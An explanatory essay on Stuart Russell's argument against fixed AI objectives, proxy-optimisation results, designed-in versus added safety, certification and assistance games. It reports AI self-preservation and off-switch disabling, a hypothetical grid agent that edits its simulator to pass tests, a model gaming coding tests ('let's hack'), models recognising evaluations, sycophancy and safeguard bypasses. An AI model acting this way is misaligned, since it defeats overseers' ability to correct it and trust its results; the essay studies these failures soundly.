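# AI Objectives Under Uncertainty About Human Preferences, and Whether Safety Belongs in the Design

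## What is an AI system's objective, and why do stated objectives go wrong?

Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems work by optimisation. Engineers express a goal in a form that a computer can score, and the system searches for the behaviour that scores best. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and lead author of a widely used AI textbook, argues that this approach becomes more dangerous as machines become more capable. He and his colleagues propose instead building machines that serve human preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from people. Safety would then be part of the design rather than an addition. The proposal aims to prevent failures in which a machine does exactly what its stated objective rewards but leaves the people who stated it worse off.

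### The vocabulary

An *objective* is what a system's choices serve to maximise or achieve, as set by its designers or its training. A navigation app's objective might be the shortest driving time. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that someone prefers. Catching a flight might get 10, for example, and missing it 0. When the outcome is uncertain, the *expected utility* of an option is the sum of the possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. A train that gets travellers to the airport in time on 80 per cent of days has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 = 8, compared with 7 for a bus that does so on 70 per cent of days.

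Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, traces the idea from the theologian Antoine Arnauld, who proposed maximising expected value in the seventeenth century, to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the twentieth. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. One condition is that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

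For tasks that unfold over many steps, engineers usually write a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each step of behaviour, and the system tries to make the total large. Russell, in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, uses backgammon as an example. Every move earns zero until the last, which earns between −192 and +192 depending on how the game ended. The reward at a given moment can differ from the utility of being in that situation, which depends on everything that comes afterwards. Smelling a rose in a garden brings a small immediate reward, but the utility of being in the garden is very different for someone about to marry and someone about to start a prison sentence.

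In probability theory, a *prior* is the set of probabilities someone holds before seeing a piece of evidence, and a *posterior* is the set they hold after taking it into account. Suppose people make their preferred drink nine mornings in ten, and a household robot starts with a 50 per cent probability that its owner prefers coffee to tea. If the robot sees the owner make coffee, its posterior probability that the owner prefers coffee is 90 per cent.

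### The standard model and King Midas

In what Russell calls the *standard model*, people define an objective and the machine pursues it. This describes a route-finder that looks for the best route to a destination and a game-playing program that learns from rewards. Other fields work the same way, with control engineers minimising cost functions and economists maximising welfare. The approach works well in chess or Go, where the designers only want the program to win. But Russell calls the standard model a mistake because he sees very little chance that anyone can write down a complete and correct objective for a capable machine in the real world. It makes sense to judge people by how well they achieve their objectives, because those objectives are their own, but a machine's objective is somebody else's attempt to describe what they want.

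The classic illustration is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and starved when his food did. He did want gold, but his wish was an incomplete statement of what he wanted, and the power that granted it was strong enough for the omission to matter.

These worries are as old as the field. In a 1951 Manchester lecture, *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*, Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. Russell reads the lecture as a warning about badly stated objectives, but Turing did not give that as the cause. The mathematician Norbert Wiener came closer to that idea in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He imagined a military machine that learns from war games whose rules for victory differ from what the country wants.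 Such a machine could win on points at the cost of national survival. In Wiener's other example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity bankrupts its owner by making bottles that nobody will buy. Wiener wrote that people needed to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...".

Omissions like these already occur in ordinary products. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine about getting stuck in San Francisco behind self-driving cars that had stopped to avoid a moving object such as a plastic bag in the wind. People say they want "collision avoidance" from such a car, and only later realise that they also want it to reach its destination. The same article describes how YouTube's recommendation system, built to maximise viewing time, led viewers towards increasingly extreme videos.

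### Why leaving something out does harm

A machine will often interfere with things its objective does not mention, because the things people value compete for the same money, time, space and attention. Optimisation can take these resources from anything the objective omits and use them for what it includes, with no penalty for the loss.

A small example shows how bad this can get. A machine divides a budget of 100 between two goods, in amounts x and y, and the true value of a division is ln x + ln y. The natural logarithm, ln, rises more and more slowly as a quantity grows and falls without limit as the quantity approaches zero, so each extra unit of a good adds less value than the last, and having almost none of either good is a disaster. But the machine's stated objective is "maximise x".

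| x | y | Machine's score (x) | True value (ln x + ln y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 10 | 6.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 7.8 |
| 90 | 10 | 90 | 6.8 |
| 99 | 1 | 99 | 4.6 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 99.99 | 0.0 |
| 99.9999 | 0.0001 | 99.9999 | −4.6 |

If x starts out scarce, the machine at first raises true value, which peaks at about 7.8 when the split is even. After that, every gain in the score lowers true value. True value falls fastest relative to the score's gains near the end. Between the fourth and sixth rows, the score improves by about 1 per cent while true value drops by 9.2, and true value keeps dropping for as long as the machine can find even a little more y to convert. A weak optimiser that stopped at x = 60 would have done little damage.

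Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) proved in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that this is a general pattern. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, and utility rises with each of them. A shared resource constraint means that nobody can raise all the attributes indefinitely, and each attribute has a minimum value. The machine receives a *proxy*, a stand-in for the true utility function that includes only some of the attributes. It then improves the proxy, by any method, as far as the constraint allows.

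Their first theorem is that if the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. The proof is short. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly without reducing the proxy score, then use the freed resources to improve an attribute that the proxy includes. That would raise the score, so the process could not yet have converged.

That alone need not be a disaster, since the floor might be tolerable. The second theorem gives conditions under which optimising the proxy eventually pushes true utility below any given level, however low. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either physically impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. These conditions are natural where returns diminish, as they do in the table. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell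 illustrate the result with a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but reward only the first two, which are easier to measure. True utility rises, levels off and then falls, whichever two of the four attributes the designers reward.

### How far the result reaches

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2026) accepts the first theorem but criticizes the second. He points out that the unlimited loss depends on the floor being low enough. If y cannot fall below 1 in the budget example, the machine stops at 99 and 1, with a true value of 4.6. That is worse than starting with an even split of the budget, but better than starting with 5 of each good, which has a true value of 3.2. Neth also objects that the condition excludes every utility function with a lowest possible value, even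 though a bad proxy can clearly do harm when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth's substitute is more modest and easier to believe. If some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and any attainable world with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than today's, then optimising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than if the machine had done nothing. A university department that rewards only the number of papers published meets these conditions if its papers currently have some significance and no quantity of worthless papers would make up for losing it. This is enough for Russell's argument, which requires the harm to be serious but not infinite. Like the original theorems, though, Neth's result concerns the long run and does not show how soon the harm begins.

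An objective that lists everything that matters can still go wrong if it trades the items off at the wrong rate, as Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They describe a restaurant system that cares about both meals served and customer satisfaction, but whose optimum may still be a huge number of meals that nobody enjoys. The same problem arises in the budget example if "maximise x" is replaced with "maximise 0.99 ln x + 0.01 ln y". The new objective counts both goods and rises with each, but the best split is 99 to 1. Cross and colleagues prove only that such objectives exist, and they acknowledge that their model leaves open how often training would produce one.

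A stated objective can also go wrong by treating a means as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a small example in which the proxy matches the true reward everywhere except at one intermediate state on the way to the goal, where it gives a reward one-twentieth the size of the goal's. The best policy under that proxy is to stay in the intermediate state forever, because the agent receives the smaller reward at every step there but would receive the goal's reward only rarely.

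*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) puts a lower bound on how much information a designer must convey to get an objective right, for objectives that score outcomes rather than the actions that lead to them. The objective must contain enough information to identify a great many safe outcomes, because most of them will turn out to be unattainable. For a software agent that runs an electricity grid, the paper suggests, one outcome might take terabytes to describe, and the list might run to millions or billions of outcomes. These figures deserve some caution because the main proof assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, which is not true of human values. An extension relaxes this assumption only partly, by letting the machine generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between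 groups. The paper's account of how the grid agent goes wrong is easier to accept. Rewarded for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests, the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. Only a competent system could do this, since one acting at random would be unlikely to get a code change accepted.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that a machine with an imperfect objective can do better than no machine at all if its capabilities are limited by the right amount. The upper rows of the table show the same pattern, and so do experiments on language models. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites 2023 work by Gao and colleagues, who optimised models against a proxy for quality. As the optimisation grew stronger, performance by a gold-standard measure first improved and then declined.

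Even careful programmers make these mistakes. Economists have long known that no contract can provide for every circumstance, because foresight is limited and drafting is costly. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares reward functions to such contracts and concludes that errors in reward functions are fundamental, "not merely the result of poor engineering".

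### Why a machine might resist correction

Designers who cannot get the objective right the first time can watch what happens and revise it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse this remedy, letting the human replace the proxy or switch the machine off at regular intervals. If the machine wastes no resources, the human can secure steady improvement by always naming the attributes that matter most at the moment, as long as the world does not change much between revisions. Wiener had seen the difficulty with that last condition, which is that a machine may work so fast that its owners "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

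The remedy also requires the machine to allow the revision, and a fixed objective gives it a reason not to. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems will tend to preserve their own existence whatever their goals are. This self-preservation is *instrumental*, meaning that the system values survival only as a means to its goal. Russell gives the example of a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee: "it is hard to fetch the coffee if you are dead". Turing suggested in a 1951 radio talk that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. By Omohundro's argument, a sufficiently capable machine would foresee this and disable the switch. If it takes its objective to be complete and correct, it learns nothing about what it ought to do from seeing a human reach for the switch, and being switched off would only lower its score. The argument assumes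 a system that plans ahead and can work out what the switch does. Neth notes some signs of shutdown resistance in current language models but adds that it is unclear how much of this is role-play.

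## Should safety be designed in or added afterwards?

If a machine may resist correction, its makers cannot count on being able to fix it after they build it. Russell's slogan is that researchers should stop trying to make AI safe and start making safe AI. Much of the safety work on current systems instead adds protections to a system whose basic design served some other purpose. The choice is less stark than the slogan suggests, partly because people can mean different things by "built-in" safety.

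### Three meanings of "built in"

Safety can be built into the *objective*, so that the system's goal gives it no reason to do harm or resist correction. Russell proposes a machine that serves human preferences without fully knowing them. Such a machine has a reason to accept correction, because it can learn about those preferences from the correction.

Safety can also come from a system's *architecture*, meaning how its parts fit together and what they allow it to do. DFKI's *IASEAI‘2026 Conference*, a report from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, describes one such architecture, called GRACE. Its "moral module" uses logical rules to determine which actions are permissible, and learns these rules from a "moral instructor", typically a human. A "decision module" wraps around an AI agent and chooses the most practical step within those limits, while a "guardian" monitors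 compliance. The researchers illustrated GRACE with an AI therapy assistant.

A simpler architectural measure is to leave out abilities the job does not need. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) distinguishes autonomy, generality and intelligence within a domain. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent in one narrow domain but has no autonomy. A robotic lawnmower is autonomous but has little generality or intelligence. Both are easy to control, and the hardest systems to control combine all three properties.

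The third meaning is a *requirement throughout development*, and it applies to developers rather than machines. They must define safe behaviour before they build, choose designs that can deliver it, and produce evidence of it before release. A company could meet or fail this requirement with either a fixed-objective system or Russell's approach.

"Added afterwards" usually covers filters that block dangerous requests and answers, late training that teaches an otherwise finished model to refuse, monitoring during use, and rules about who may use a system and for what. The line between these and designed-in safety is blurred. Late training changes the model itself, even though it comes after the model has acquired most of its knowledge. GRACE is an architecture, but the agent inside it could be an ordinary one from another company, in which case GRACE's modules would work much like an elaborate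 filter. For Russell's argument, when engineers add a protection matters less than whether the system's optimisation works against it.

### Why optimisation finds the gaps

Suppose a machine draws up n plans, discards those that a safety filter rejects, and carries out the highest-scoring plan that remains. One plan in 100 is harmful, and harmful plans score best because they cut corners. The filter catches 99 per cent of them, so one plan in 10,000 is harmful and gets through. In general, if a share p of all plans is harmful and gets through, the chance that the machine carries out a harmful one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

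| Plans considered | Chance of harm, one filter | Chance of harm, two independent filters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | effectively 100% | 63% |

The filter is equally accurate in every row, and only the search becomes more thorough. This is the core of the claim that a capable optimiser works around external constraints. The optimiser doesn't need malice or any awareness of the filter. A machine that could predict the filter's mistakes would produce even worse results, since it could exploit them deliberately instead of finding them by chance.

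The example assumes that harmful plans score higher than harmless ones. If they scored lower, a longer search would make the machine safer. Putting safety in the objective is an attempt to change the scores, while a filter removes some plans without changing the scores.

Current systems already show some of this behaviour. Casper and Mindermann cite work by Baker and colleagues in which a model found weaknesses in how its programming work was scored, wrote "let's hack", and produced solutions that passed the tests without solving the problems. Some models can also recognise safety tests, which makes good results harder to trust. *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails* (Dhar and Sedoc, 2026) mentions an October 2026 report from the AI company Anthropic that some of its agents had acted illegally by exploiting flaws in government websites. These cases show that systems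 get around particular obstacles, but they do not show a general drive to defeat oversight.

People search for gaps too. In one competition that Casper and Mindermann describe, participants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems in commercial use. Developers have made such attacks much harder work, but attackers still succeed consistently.

There is also some direct evidence on early versus late measures. O'Brien and colleagues (2025, cited by Casper and Mindermann) removed text about biological hazards from the data for a model's first and largest stage of training. The model was then more than ten times as resistant to later attempts to teach it the dangerous material as models that received protective training afterwards. Methods that try to erase knowledge from a finished model have withstood only several hundred steps of hostile retraining. This is good evidence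 for acting early to limit a model's knowledge, but it doesn't show that a model's objective is equally easy to shape at the start.

### Bridges, aircraft and electric wiring

Russell often points out that civil engineers have no separate specialism in bridges that stay up, because staying up is part of what they mean by a bridge. The comparison expresses a good professional standard, but it is weaker as a guide to method, because bridge builders know a great deal about loads and materials and have still failed to foresee some dangers. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in 1940, four months after opening, because its designers had not understood how a steady wind could make the deck twist. Engineers now test for this in wind tunnels, so some of the safety in today's bridge designs comes from what they learned after a bridge fell.

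Russell's main comparison in 2026 is with aircraft. InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on a piece in *The Guardian*, relays his point that a new aircraft may enter service only once it has passed every test and the government has certified it, even if that takes more than a year. He compares the alternative to Boeing launching a new aircraft every year and hoping to finish the tests in time.

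Russell says in *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), an interview with the German business newspaper Handelsblatt, that makers of advanced AI should have to prove that it is safe and benefits people. He concedes that it is hard to define exactly what "safe" means for AI, while it is fairly easy for the aircraft that regulators certify.

Another problem is that testing alone could never demonstrate a risk as low as Russell wants. According to InternetUA, he wants the risk of losing control of superintelligent systems to be about one in 100 million per year, and contrasts this with the one in ten or one in five that some heads of AI companies estimate. If a system runs for N years without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its yearly failure rate is below roughly 3/N. To show a rate below one in 100 million, they would need about 300 million years of operation, added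 up across all copies, without one loss of control.

Aviation has the same problem. Regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, and no manufacturer flies a prototype for that long. Engineers instead calculate the figure from the failure rates of individual parts and evidence that these parts fail independently. A large neural network has no comparable list of parts with known failure rates. The analogy therefore supports Russell's standard of proof, but it also shows that little of the method for meeting that standard exists for neural networks. One possible route is formal guarantees, which replace some of the testing with mathematical proof.

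Certification can also fail. The larger engines on Boeing's 737 MAX changed how the aircraft handled, and Boeing compensated with software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Regulators certified the aircraft, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Someone who favours designing safety in can fairly say that Boeing added software to make up for a problem in the aircraft's basic shape. But the case also shows that certification depends on how well the regulator understands the system.

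Russell's third precedent is domestic electricity, which in its early days often caused fires and electrocutions. Insurers backed a testing body, Underwriters Laboratories, and Russell argues that without it people would have been much slower to adopt electricity. The example is a good answer to the complaint that regulation stifles innovation, but it fits poorly with demands for proof of safety in advance, because the standards came after the fires.

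How much that matters depends on what kind of technology AI is. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor group AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but were still "normal". They contrast this with views that treat AI as something like a separate species. If they are right, learning from early accidents is a reasonable plan for AI too. Russell's argument is strongest for systems so capable that people could not recover from the first serious failure.

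### The case for adding protection

Industries that design for safety still add layers of protection, because they expect some of the design to be wrong. The psychologist James Reason compared such layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, part of the reactor core melted, but the containment building, which the designers had included in case other parts of the plant failed, kept almost all of the radioactive material inside.

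The table above shows this in figures. Adding a second filter lets the machine consider 100 times as many plans at the same level of risk, but only if that filter catches 99 per cent of the harmful plans that the first one misses. If both filters have the same blind spot, the second adds nothing. A search process may well find harmful plans that both filters miss, whereas molten fuel does not search for the weak point in a containment building. Casper and Mindermann note that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, so people may struggle to check the oversight itself. An overseer built from similar data by similar methods might share the blind spots of the system it oversees.

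Another argument for adding safety measures later is that designers cannot foresee every failure. Russell agrees, and the proposal starts from the impossibility of writing down a complete objective. A machine that learns preferences during use should be able to handle a preference that no designer thought of. But the designers still have to give the machine a model of how human behaviour reveals preferences, and they can get that model wrong in ways they did not foresee.

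Developers also learn things from testing and use that they do not learn from theory. For example, they recently trained chatbots to give answers that users approved of, and the chatbots learned to pander to users' opinions. Casper and Mindermann link this behaviour to mental health crises and suicides among users, and report that research and the analysis of incidents have since improved how developers specify behaviour. Because users were harmed before developers learned this lesson, the case supports closer examination before release, and small trials, at least as much as it supports relying on experience.

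Dhar and Sedoc go furthest in this direction. They consider hard guarantees from the technology practically impossible, and want legislation and company self-monitoring to limit how people use AI and what consequences it has. They draw on several years of building DBOT, a system of cooperating agents that imitates the methods of Aswath Damodaran, a well-known expert on valuing shares. One agent turns growth rates, margins and the cost of capital into a share price, while others compare companies or write the report. Limits on use suit a system like DBOT because an investor can read its valuation and reject it, but they suit an agent that acts by itself on other people's websites less well, because the harm may come before anyone has made a decision about use. Dhar and Sedoc aim to prevent foreseeable harms, but they say the technology keeps creating unforeseen uses.

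Design-first methods may arrive too late. Scott (2026), in *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks*, supports slowing the release of increasingly unsafe models, partly to allow time to develop AI that is safe by design, which implies that such AI is not ready. These methods may also sacrifice too much usefulness. Casper and Mindermann expect safe design always to involve some trade-off with useful capabilities, and a company that accepts a large loss of usefulness, or *safety tax*, may lose its customers to one that does not. Both points are reasons to protect the systems that people are using in the meantime, but neither shows that Russell is wrong about what a safe system would look like.

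The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) combines the approaches in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* He argues that developers should shape both an AI's motivations and its options well enough that they can safely use its work to improve the situation, above all by making the next generation of AI safe. Limiting the AI's options reduces the damage if its motivations are flawed, and good motivations make safety less dependent on those limits. Because both kinds of measure are uncertain, using both is more sensible than relying entirely on one. Carlsmith's proposal still leaves open which should take priority when they compete for money or time.

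### The order that engineers and lawmakers use

Safety engineers settled a version of this question for machinery long ago. Under ISO 12100, the international standard on designing safe machines, designers first remove hazards or reduce risk through the design itself. They then add guards and other protective devices against the remaining risks, and finally warn users about any risk that is left. If two moving parts could crush a hand, for example, the designer first tries to make the gap too narrow for a hand to enter or the force too weak to injure one. The order makes sense because a narrow gap still protects workers who remove guards or ignore warning signs.

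Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are a close parallel in AI. Casper and Mindermann point out that users can easily switch off external safeguards on these models, such as content filters, and that filtering the training data is currently among the best ways to make the models resistant to tampering.

The European Union's AI Act contains a similar ranking. Article 9 requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to run a risk-management process throughout the system's lifetime. They must eliminate or reduce risks through design and development as far as technically feasible, control the risks they cannot eliminate, and give the system's users information and, where appropriate, training. Under the Act as passed in 2024, these requirements would apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission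 proposed postponing that date to December 2027 at the latest. Separate articles cover general-purpose models.

Both rules support Russell's view that safe design should come first, but they also require guards and information. The words "as far as technically feasible" also matter a great deal, because a provider who knows no inherently safe way to build a capable AI system can comply while relying heavily on controls. How strongly the law favors design in practice therefore depends on the design methods available.

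The Singapore Consensus is an attempt to say which methods researchers should work on. It came out of a meeting in May 2026 and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, among them staff of leading AI companies and government institutes. Russell sat on its steering committee, so its sympathy for design is not independent support for Russell's view. Casper and Mindermann organise the technical agenda around the stages of ordinary safety engineering:

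- *Specification* defines the behaviour that developers want, and *validation* checks that this behaviour would actually serve users and society. Researchers need better ways to turn human feedback and oversight into something an automated system can use. Assistance games appear here as one way for a system to learn goals that its user has not fully stated, with the warning that people's preferences may be changeable or incomplete.
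- *Design* covers the choice of training data, honesty, resistance to attack and the removal of hazardous abilities. Developers can run an agent in a closed environment, for instance, or use a less capable model where a simple one will do.
- *Verification* asks whether the finished system meets its specification. Its methods include *red-teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour, and the results can feed into a *safety case*, a structured argument that the risk is acceptably low.
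- *Control* begins once the system exists. Priorities include real-time monitoring, ways to intervene while an agent is running, keeping models' written reasoning honest and readable, and checking that AI overseers are themselves trustworthy.

The 2026 edition adds another area, societal resilience, because growing numbers of incidents showed that prevention was not enough. Casper and Mindermann also judge that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, such as late training, red-teaming and monitoring. At least some of the harm therefore comes from companies failing to use these methods, rather than from the standard model. A new kind of objective would not fix that failure, but making safety a requirement throughout development might.

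### Values in the design process

Research on the ethics of technology also led to the idea of addressing values early in design. In the 1990s Batya Friedman and colleagues began developing *value-sensitive design*, a method for taking account of human values throughout the making of a technology. Designers identify everyone the technology will affect, including non-users, study what those people care about, and examine which technical features help or hinder those values. In one project, the group changed the Mozilla web browser to make users more aware of cookies, the small files websites use to track visitors, so that their consent would be better informed.

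In value-sensitive design, designers learn about values while they build, which fits reasonably well with Russell's proposal that the machine keep learning about them in use. Friedman's method also shows that somebody has to decide whose values count, an issue left out of the simplest version of Russell's model, which has one human and one machine.

The research communities behind these ideas have often been at odds. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 papers on AI safety, using software to group topics and then coding the risks and remedies by hand. Ethics papers focused more on injustice and existing harms, while safety papers focused more on anticipating risks from AI's growing capabilities. Both were concerned about transparency, reproducibility and inadequate governance.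 These shared concerns are mostly about how organisations develop and account for AI, so the common ground seems to lie more in requirements on development than in any particular objective for the machine. The comparison is limited because it used only titles and abstracts and left out ethics research published outside those two conferences.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways for the camps to deal with each other: open confrontation, disengagement, polite coexistence without real exchange, and critical bridging, which means working on common problems while keeping disagreements in view. They recommend critical bridging and name the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose president is Russell, as an existing example. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The path to safe, ethical AI* describes the association's first conference, held in Paris in February 2025, which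 ended with a ten-point call to action. The association's mission is to "ensure that AI systems are guaranteed to operate safely and ethically", a demanding standard. At the conference, Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the work comparing reward functions to incomplete contracts, said that "we don't currently know what limits and requirements and standards" to impose. She wanted governments to build the legal capacity to act anyway.

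### Russell's call for certification

Russell argued for such standards during much of 2026. In a June *Guardian* column, he called for licensing, with minimum safety standards that would apply before companies build and release frontier systems, according to AI Brief's *Stuart Russell warns AI regulation may wait for disaster* (2026). Licensing at the building stage is closer to a design requirement than testing the finished product is.

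In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that improvements in AI capabilities be slowed so that risk prevention could keep up. He compared this to the safety car in Formula One, which slows the race without stopping it. Russell objected that safety requirements should not depend on how much time a slowdown provides. But InternetUA reports that Russell also saw some agreement, because Amodei wanted models that reach a certain level of capability to need certificates that they meet defined safety criteria. They still differ over what happens if the criteria prove too hard to meet. Russell's rule would keep a system off the market until it met them.

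Russell returned to the subject in October, after OpenAI dropped a planned model because of poor results in alignment tests. In The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, Russell said of the decision, "I think it's about time." InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026) gives a fuller account of the interview. Russell first used the term "value alignment" in 2014 and now regrets it, because it leads people to think that the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what they want. Russell calls that goal unattainable. Russell also considers it a mistake to treat alignment as something developers do once before leaving the system to run by itself. The interview repeated Russell's case against fixed objectives and call for mandatory government certification before release.

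If nobody can align a machine perfectly, it is unclear what a safety certificate would certify. It could certify less than full alignment. Governments could draw *red lines* around specific unacceptable behaviours and require developers to show, before release, that a system will not cross them. This makes "safe" easier to define, but a system that crosses none of them could still serve its users badly.

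The other answer is to certify the design. Russell has suggested that once the theory is complete, researchers should agree on templates for building beneficial AI, which would give regulators something concrete to require. Such a template would have to show that the machine behaves acceptably while it does not know what people want. Russell acknowledges that enforcement would still be a problem, given how poorly governments have contained malicious software.

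## How can a machine pursue an objective it does not know?

Russell's answer rests on three principles, which he set out in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*:

1. The machine has one objective, which is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, the machine does not know for certain what those preferences are.
3. Whatever the machine learns about them comes ultimately from human behaviour.

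The first principle rules out giving the machine goals of its own, so its survival matters only as far as it benefits people. In a sense the objective is still fixed, as when a shopper is told to buy whatever is on a list before seeing the list. The principle also differs from making a machine want what people want. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) give the example of a robot that watches people in the morning and correctly infers that they want coffee, but should not start wanting coffee itself.

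The second principle requires the designer to supply a prior over possible preferences. The prior has to be broad, because updating on evidence multiplies probabilities, so a probability that starts at zero stays at zero. If the prior covers only coffee and tea, the robot will never infer that someone wants water.

The third principle requires a model of how people with different preferences would behave. Behaviour here includes speech, purchases and pushing a robot's arm out of the way. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, explained on the podcast TalkRL that even the state of a room is evidence. Vases break easily and can't be unbroken, so a robot that finds intact vases in a room people use can infer that people prefer them whole. Such inferences can be wrong because people often act against their own preferences. The machine also keeps receiving evidence while it is in use, whereas in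 the standard model people state the whole objective before the machine starts work.

### The assistance game

An *assistance game* puts these principles into mathematical form. It has two players, a human and a machine, and the following parts:

- *S*, the set of possible states of the world.
- *Aᴴ* and *Aᴿ*, the actions open to the human and to the machine (R stands for robot).
- *T*, the transition probabilities. *T*(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) is the chance that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the players take actions aᴴ and aᴿ.
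- *Θ*, the set of preferences the human might have. One member of the set, θ, describes the preferences the human does have, and only the human observes it.
- *R*(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), a reward function that the two players share.
- *P₀*, the prior over the starting state and θ, which both players know.
- *γ*, a discount factor between 0 and 1, which can make later rewards count for less.

At each step both players see the state of the world and each other's actions. (In some versions the human moves first and the machine responds.) A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions in light of what a player has seen so far. The human's policy can depend on θ, but the machine's cannot. An optimal solution is a pair of policies that maximises the expected total of discounted rewards:

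E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ) ]

The machine has to do well by this measure without seeing the scores, which would reveal θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that there is always an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the current state and the machine's posterior over θ. The machine can therefore discard the details of past behaviour once it has updated on them.

Much of this work predates the name. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) described an assistant that can observe the world and the user's actions but not the user's goal. One such assistant watched people click through folders on a computer, guessed which folder they were looking for and offered shortcuts to it. In two game-like tests with human subjects, assistants built on the same model substantially reduced the work people had to do.

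Fern and colleagues treated the user's policy as a fixed part of the environment, like the layout of the folders. The 2016 model instead makes the human a player who can adapt to the machine. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called this game *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), after *inverse reinforcement learning*, a family of methods that infer the reward function behind observed behaviour.

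### When uncertainty about the reward matters

Being uncertain about the objective does not by itself change how a machine behaves. Suppose that a machine will receive no more evidence about θ. It should judge each plan by its expected total reward, averaged over the possible values of θ. But the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the machine would get the same answer from a single reward function:

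R̄(s, a) = Σ_θ P(θ) R(s, a; θ)

A standard-model machine with R̄ as its fixed objective would make exactly the same choices.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that makes office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to its owner and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If the robot believes θ is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1/3, it should act as if θ were exactly 1/6, the mean. It can make 90 of one item or 50 of each. Ninety staples are worth 75 on average and the mixed batch is worth 50, so the robot makes 90 staples and its uncertainty has no further effect.

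The equivalence no longer holds when the machine can learn something before it commits to an action. Suppose a household robot initially assigns equal probability to its owner wanting coffee or tea. The owner makes small gestures, such as reaching towards the coffee tin. The robot assumes that its owner is *noisily rational*, meaning that the owner chooses better options more often than worse ones and makes fewer errors when the stakes are higher. In the usual form of this assumption, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's value to the owner and β measures how reliably the owner chooses. If β is 1 and the right gesture is worth 2 more than the wrong one, each right gesture favours the owner's true preference by e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1.

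Each gesture towards coffee multiplies the odds of coffee by e², so after n gestures the probability of coffee is 1/(1 + e⁻²ⁿ). The right drink has a value of 1 and the wrong one −5. If the probability of coffee is p, serving it has an expected value of p − 5(1 − p), or 6p − 5. Asking reduces the value by 0.1 but always leads to the right drink, so its expected value is 0.9.

| Gestures towards coffee | Probability of coffee | Value of serving coffee | Value of asking | Best choice |
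|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | −2.00 | 0.90 | Ask |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.28 | 0.90 | Ask |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.89 | 0.90 | Ask |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.99 | 0.90 | Serve coffee |

The robot should stop asking once the probability passes about 0.983, and two gestures leave it just short of that. The threshold is higher when a mistake would be worse. Two gestures would be enough if the wrong drink were worth −1, but if it were worth −50, perhaps because of an allergy, the robot should still ask after three.

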